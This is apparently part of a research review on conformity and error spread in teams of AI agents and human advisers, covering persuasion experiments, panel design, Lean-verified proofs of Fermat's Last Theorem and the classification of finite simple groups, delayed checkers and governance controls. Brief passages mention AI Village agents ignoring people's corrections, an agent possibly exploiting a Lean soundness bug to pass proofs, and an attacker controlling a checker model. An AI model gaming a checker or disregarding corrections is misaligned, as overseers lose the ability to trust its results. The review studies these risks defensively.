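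| Blue and green, with no meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The rise from 13.3% to 17.4% for fellow AIs is statistically significant, but the drop to 11.8% for people is not. So the models gave extra weight to AI majorities without clearly discounting human ones. The effect may come more from group membership than from AI, since the meaningless colours produced a gap twice as large. The prompt also described the other AIs as "AI assistants like you", which encouraged the models to identify with them.

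Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a much stronger preference for "experts" over other language models. They told four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it on 37% of reading questions if it came from "experts" and 16% if it came from other language models. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the figures were 39% and 16%. But the models followed "friends" only about as often as they followed other language models. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they aren't comparable with Soffer and colleagues' rates.

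When one human expert and one language model disagreed, the models tested rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time. The two studies' results are compatible if models respond to expertise and shared group membership but give no special weight to someone merely for being human. If so, a false claim of expertise would easily mislead them.

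A person may have trouble correcting a group of agents even when the person is right. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment with models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% on average. The increase was smallest when the groups were AIs and people. This effect could have contributed to agents in the AI Village ignoring people's corrections, although the agents' memory notes are a simpler explanation.

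Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when their peers were unlabelled. Whether the wrong majority came from the model's own group also no longer made a significant difference on average. Labelling the peers as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%.

### How many advisers to show

Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the only direct test using tasks with correct answers, supports using a small panel. Three advisers worked better than one on two of the three tasks, and five brought no clear gain. Voting theory helps explain why people may get little from a larger panel even when its majority is more reliable.

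If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin of the vote matters. With advisers who are right 70% of the time, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. A three-to-two majority has a margin of one, so it's right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser. Five such advisers split three to two in 44% of cases, and the reader then works through five explanations for no extra information. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, three-to-two splits did not significantly improve people's accuracy, whereas four-to-one majorities improved it in every task.

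Larger panels also look divided more often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel splits with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the panel splits in 61%. When advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel splits more often than its majority is right. For advisers who are right 70% of the time, this first happens with 14 advisers.

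Some doubt about a divided panel is justified. A panel of 14 of these advisers has a correct majority 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits eight to six. A person who sees the split might still trust the panel too little, so software could display the 84.5% figure next to the vote. Sasahara and colleagues leave open how people would respond to such splits. Their calculation also assumes that the advisers are independent, but a panel of real models usually has far fewer effective votes than members.

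### Whether to reveal a shared model

If the three advisers in the earlier example are copies that always give the same answer, that answer has a 70% chance of being right, not 93%. A person who doesn't know they are copies will be too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses mathematically how people can double-count evidence that they and the AI share.

Lee and Lee propose that chat interfaces should show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and point out when several agents are reusing the same evidence. They haven't tested this, and none of the experiments described here varied what people knew about how the agents were related. Disclosure might not be enough, because Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related signals as independent. It could also backfire, since Lee and Lee's participants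 often hardened their views when they suspected that the agents were coordinating. A more cautious design, also untested, would merge the answers of copies into one before anyone sees them, so that people don't have to correct for the duplication themselves.

### Whether to include a dissenter

Researchers have tested dissent more than the other options, with mixed results. Lee and Lee assigned some agents to dissent, but measured only opinion and confidence. Tsuchiya and Baba measured accuracy in panels where dissent arose without being assigned.

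Their figures give a rough idea of when an artificial dissenter would help, if people responded to it as they did to a real one. Adding a dissenter to a unanimous panel makes people keep more of their own answers, both right and wrong. In the income task, this would make people more accurate only if the panel was right in fewer than 47% of its disagreements with them. For the reoffending and dating tasks, the threshold is about 60%. A dissenter that always objects would therefore make people less accurate when the panel is right more often than that. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, the unconvinced listener likewise weakened the effect of sensible advice about food.

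A dissenter may do better by pointing to evidence the group has neglected. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate in human teams predicting risks. The model challenged each team's conclusion, which led members to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under some conditions. People assigned to this role often argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying, and an AI might avoid that problem.

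### Whether people should answer first

People who answer before they see advice have a judgment of their own to compare with it. Tsuchiya and Baba asked everyone to do this, and Lee and Lee asked for everyone's opinion at the start. Neither experiment can show whether answering first helped, because neither had a group that saw the agents' views first.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger form of independence, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. They compared the results with those of people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

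The separate judgments were more accurate than judgments made with AI advice in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they accepted it only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently agreed with the correct AI 71% of the time. However, when the AI was wrong, people with advice rejected it 80% of the time, while the second person disagreed with it 47% of the time. Separate judgments were therefore 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. They were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

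This doesn't isolate the benefit of answering first, because the procedure also adds a second person's judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. Some of the gain would probably remain if the first person had seen the advice before answering. The procedure also involved only one AI. A panel of AIs with a shared blind spot could make its weakness worse, because if software counted each copy as a separate judgment, their unanimous wrong answer would outvote anyone who saw the problem correctly.

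## Checkers inside AI teams, and what they can and cannot catch

When a group decides for itself what to believe, copies of one model can outvote a person who is right. Some teams of AI agents instead let a program outside the conversation decide. In 2026 such teams produced two very large mathematical proofs, and a program checked every step. Most other work can't be checked by a program, so the checker is usually another model, which can be wrong or late.

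### Two proofs by teams of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer's question had exposed a gap in an earlier version, which took him a year to repair. Formalising such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check each step.

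Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents formalized the theorem over 11 days in August 2026, writing about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but left the rest of the mathematics to the agents.

The agents failed in their early attempts because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof, so it didn't have to rely on its own memory or another agent's.

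*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. They had more mathematical help than the first team. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had proved.

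The other proof concerns finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The proof that mathematicians' list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version with 43.1 million lines.

Axiom's project also tested published arguments that a large group of people had believed. Most of the problems it exposed were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports an issue in a published argument for the theorem and explains that the team took a different route. Part of the reasoning behind the classification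 needed repair, although the classification itself was true.

### Why a false step doesn't spread

The core of Lean is a program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how many agents believe the step, how confidently they state it, or whether it has a label such as "verified by admin".

Suppose an agent wants to prove theorem A and sees that it would follow from lemmas B and C. On Prove2Me, it can write a proof of A that uses both lemmas before anyone has proved them. Lean checks that A follows from B and C, but the platform doesn't count A as proved until they are proved too. If C is false, nobody can prove it, so A stays open until someone finds a proof that doesn't use C. In an ordinary conversation, the next agent might have taken C as a premise.

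A false lemma can still waste time, because agents may keep looking for a proof that doesn't exist. They can't tell from a failed attempt whether the lemma is false or just difficult, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. The AI Village agents had the same trouble interpreting their failed searches.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the August run, shows that this review caught some errors and missed others. On the last morning, a reviewer admitted that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that a particular case would work, but another agent had calculated that case and found a counterexample. That evening, about 90 minutes before the end, a different objection led an agent to re-examine a lemma it had approved. It found its own mistake and decided to post a correction. These objectors could give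 their colleagues something to work through for themselves, unlike the people who told the AI Village agents that there was no list.

Lean couldn't check the agents' estimates of how long work would take. On the fifth morning, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but its proof needed a result that was expected to take months. Such estimates affect which jobs agents choose, and they can spread through shared notes like any other claim.

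When Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved, several agents queried the platform themselves before announcing it. One told its readers that the accurate description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had checked each proof separately, so the team recompiled them all and then built them as a single Lean project. The single build also rules out circular arguments, in which two lemmas each depend on the other, much as two agents might each cite the other as the source of a rumour.

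### Checking what was proved

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. A short piece of code in the post looks like Fermat's theorem but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

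Lean would accept this as a statement but never accept a proof of it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to even values of *n*, Lean would accept a correct proof, and readers who saw only the title would think the agents had proved the whole theorem.

Readers can make a similar mistake when a paper comes with Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, covers a corollary but not the conjecture.

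This risk is small for Fermat's theorem because the statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a separate program to compare the statement with a reference version based on Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

The classification is harder to review because its statement has to define every group on the list. Buzzard estimates that the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because if a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But a definition that wrongly let in extra groups could leave the theorem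 weaker but still provable, so people need to read the definitions too.

The name of a result inside a proof can also make it sound more general than it is. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of the Fermat proof with the original papers and a second agent check the comparison. Some intermediate results applied only to the special curves that the proof needs. An agent that read "Ribet's theorem: proved" in a colleague's notes could wrongly assume that the general theorem had been proved. Anthropic warns in its documentation against citing these results as the general theorems.

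The checker can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of something false, and an agent rewarded for finished proofs might exploit it. So Anthropic also ran the proof through nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 flagged lines and concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely.

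Few people can repeat such a check in full. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulates the company on a complete proof.

### When corrections arrive late

Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in fields like programming, where a program can test the output and errors surface quickly. In law, checking takes a qualified practitioner, and for a long-range plan there may be no right answer to compare it with. Teams in such fields often use another model as the checker. That model may share the other agents' blind spots, as the panels of different models did, or an attacker may control it, as on Microsoft's platform. The other agents also keep working while it checks.

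A mathematical analysis from June 2026 examines the effect of this delay. A simplified version of its model shows the main idea. Suppose a team's sales forecast is $1 million too high, and let *x*(*t*) be the error in round *t*. A checker measures the error correctly, but its report takes two rounds to arrive. The team then adjusts its forecast by a fraction *g* of the reported error:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* × *x*(*t* − 2)

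The table starts with an error that has been 1 for three rounds. Negative numbers mean that the forecast is now too low.

| Round | Error when *g* = 0.3 | Error when *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −1.40 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −1.56 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −1.08 |
| 6 | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| 7 | −0.23 | 1.29 |
| 8 | −0.16 | 2.15 |

With the gentler correction, the forecast overshoots to an error of −0.26, and the error later rises to 0.06 and gradually settles. With the stronger one, the error falls to 0.20 after one round, but the next two reports still show an error of 1, so the team keeps cutting a forecast that is already too low. By round 13 the error is −3.20, more than three times its original size. Beliefs can't grow without limit, so a real group would be more likely to swing between extremes.

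To find where this behaviour begins, we can try solutions of the form *x*(*t*) = λᵗ, which gives λ³ = λ² − *g*. The swings die out if every solution λ, including complex ones, has a magnitude below 1, which happens when *g* is between 0 and about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. At exactly that upper limit, the error can repeat the same ten-round cycle indefinitely. If *g* is no more than 4/27, or about 0.15, the forecast in this example never overshoots.

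The longer the delay, the smaller the corrections must be to keep checking stable. The limit on *g* is 2 when reports arrive without delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.445 with three. A team can therefore make its checking more stable by checking faster or by making only part of each correction.

### Where to put a few checkers

The full analysis concerns a network of agents that influence one another. Some agents, called correctors, hold to the truth whatever the others say. The analysis separates the group's errors into patterns, such as an error that all agents share and the differences between agents. The correction has to be weak enough for the least stable pattern to settle.

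Suppose each of three agents moves towards each colleague with strength 0.1 and towards a corrector with strength 0.4, and all messages arrive two rounds late. The error the agents share follows the earlier equation with *g* = 0.4, so it settles. The differences between them follow the same equation with *g* = 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so those differences swing more and more widely. Someone who watched only the group's average would think the correction had worked. In this analysis, the system is least stable when messages between agents and reports from the checker have the same delay, as they do here.

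According to the analysis, if there are only a few correctors, they should be placed one at a time, each where it reduces the remaining error most. This differs from choosing the best individual positions. Suppose a corrector next to agent A would remove 10 units of error, one next to B 9 and one next to C 6, but A and B influence mostly the same colleagues. With a corrector already next to A, one next to B might remove only 2 more units, while one next to C would still remove 6, so the second should go next to C. This rule achieves at least 63% of the improvement from the best possible placement, because each extra corrector adds less when others are already in place.

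In experiments with five freely downloadable models, beliefs swung as predicted on tasks where they could lean to either side, but not when agents answered factual questions with evidence. A forecast can overshoot the right value, but an agent that has found a well-supported answer has nothing further to correct. Similarly, a late objection doesn't undo the proof of a lemma that Lean has accepted. This suggests that checkers should send back evidence or a corrected answer where they can, rather than only a verdict that the group is too optimistic.

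A team's structure also affects which errors last. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) notes that an error in a temporary agent's context disappears when the agent finishes, while one in the lead agent's context remains. A lead that reads 400 findings directly has 400 chances to take in an error, but if 20 helpers each summarise 20 findings, the lead reads only 20 summaries. However, the paper estimates that this arrangement preserves only about 54% of the findings a single agent would have kept, partly because about one in sixteen instructions to a helper goes off target. The summaries are a natural place for a checker, since an error in a summary outlasts the helper that wrote it.

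### A defence that adjusts trust

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* tests a defence that checks agents' claims against outside evidence, gives less weight to agents it rates as unreliable, restricts risky exchanges and can cut an agent off from the others.

In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt a colleague's claim when the colleague is confident and has an influential position in the network, and less likely the more the two agents disagree. The formula has no term for whether the claim is true. Agents can therefore favor a false claim from a confident, well-connected colleague over a true claim made hesitantly, unless something outside the exchange, such as the evidence check, intervenes.

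In the experiment, six agents of different kinds discussed 1,317 questions over five rounds. The questions came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology, is roughly how many new adoptions of a falsehood each existing adoption leads to.

| Measure | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11.8% | 7.2% |
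| Factual accuracy | 81.2% | 86.7% |
| Consistency of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.784 | 0.836 |
| Amplification of hallucinations | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Reproduction number | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Reproduction number in networks with a few highly connected agents | 1.21 | 0.92 |

A reproduction number of 1.08 would turn 100 adoptions into about 147 after five steps, while 0.81 would leave about 35. However, amplification stayed slightly above 1 with the defence, so interaction still added to hallucination overall. Amplification can stay above 1 while the reproduction number is below 1 if agents keep producing new falsehoods as old ones fade.

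None of these measures got worse, but some are weaker evidence than they look. Greater consistency is a benefit only if what the agents agree on is true. The paper also reports that "hallucination propagation resistance" rose from 0.882 to 0.928, but in both conditions this figure is exactly 1 minus the hallucination rate, so it adds no evidence. The 5.5-percentage-point gain in factual accuracy is the easiest result to interpret.

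Trivia also suits this defence because outside sources can settle most questions. In a hidden profile, the member with the decisive fact may disagree with everyone else and have no public source to support that fact. A system that isolates that member or lowers trust in it could remove the evidence the group needs most.

### Controls when agents belong to different organisations

Someone has to be in a position to install these checks. Reid and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have:

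- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims system. It can change any part of the system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules. None of them can change the others' agents by itself.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Protection depends largely on shared standards and collective action.

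Anthropic's mathematical teams were of the first kind, so the company could make every agent submit its proofs to the same grader. A firm that receives a report from a supplier's agent can check the report but usually can't inspect the messages behind it. The lineage software that Xie and colleagues tested is limited in the same way because it must read every message before delivery.

Some of the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend or discuss have more experimental support than others. The table compares them with the experimental results described earlier.

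| Control | Who could apply it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding other agents' answers until each has given its own | The organisation running the group | Tested. A vote without discussion beat debate on average in Choi and colleagues' experiments with small models |
| Using different models | The organisation running the group | Tested, with limited gains. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes |
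| Giving agents different instructions | The organisation running the group | Tested in part. Making agents more or less agreeable changed accuracy by two or three points in Yao and colleagues' debates |
| Changing the order in which agents speak | The organisation running the group | Recommended |
| Standards for identifying agents | Standards bodies and shared platforms | Proposed, with the standards still to be developed |
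| Shared methods for testing groups of agents | Researchers and standards bodies | Proposed, with early methods such as Yu and colleagues' error tracing |

A single organisation can apply most of the tested controls to its own agents. The controls would probably also work across organisations if all the participants agreed to use them, but in each experiment one operator controlled the whole group. The experiments also do not show what happens when a participant gains by breaking the rules, for example by reading others' answers early.

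Agent identity matters more when the participants are strangers. A standard could reveal when one attacker controls several accounts, as on Microsoft's platform, if it linked each agent to the person or company responsible for it rather than showing only that each account was a genuine agent.

Organisations can also require a person's approval before an agent acts. This works only if the person can judge the request, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents may overwhelm human oversight before anyone can step in. If approvers treated agents' requests the way people treated AI advice in Berger and colleagues' data, they would stop many errors but also a good deal of useful work. Approvers who see only the agents' final recommendation may also be relying on a summary that leaves out earlier doubts.
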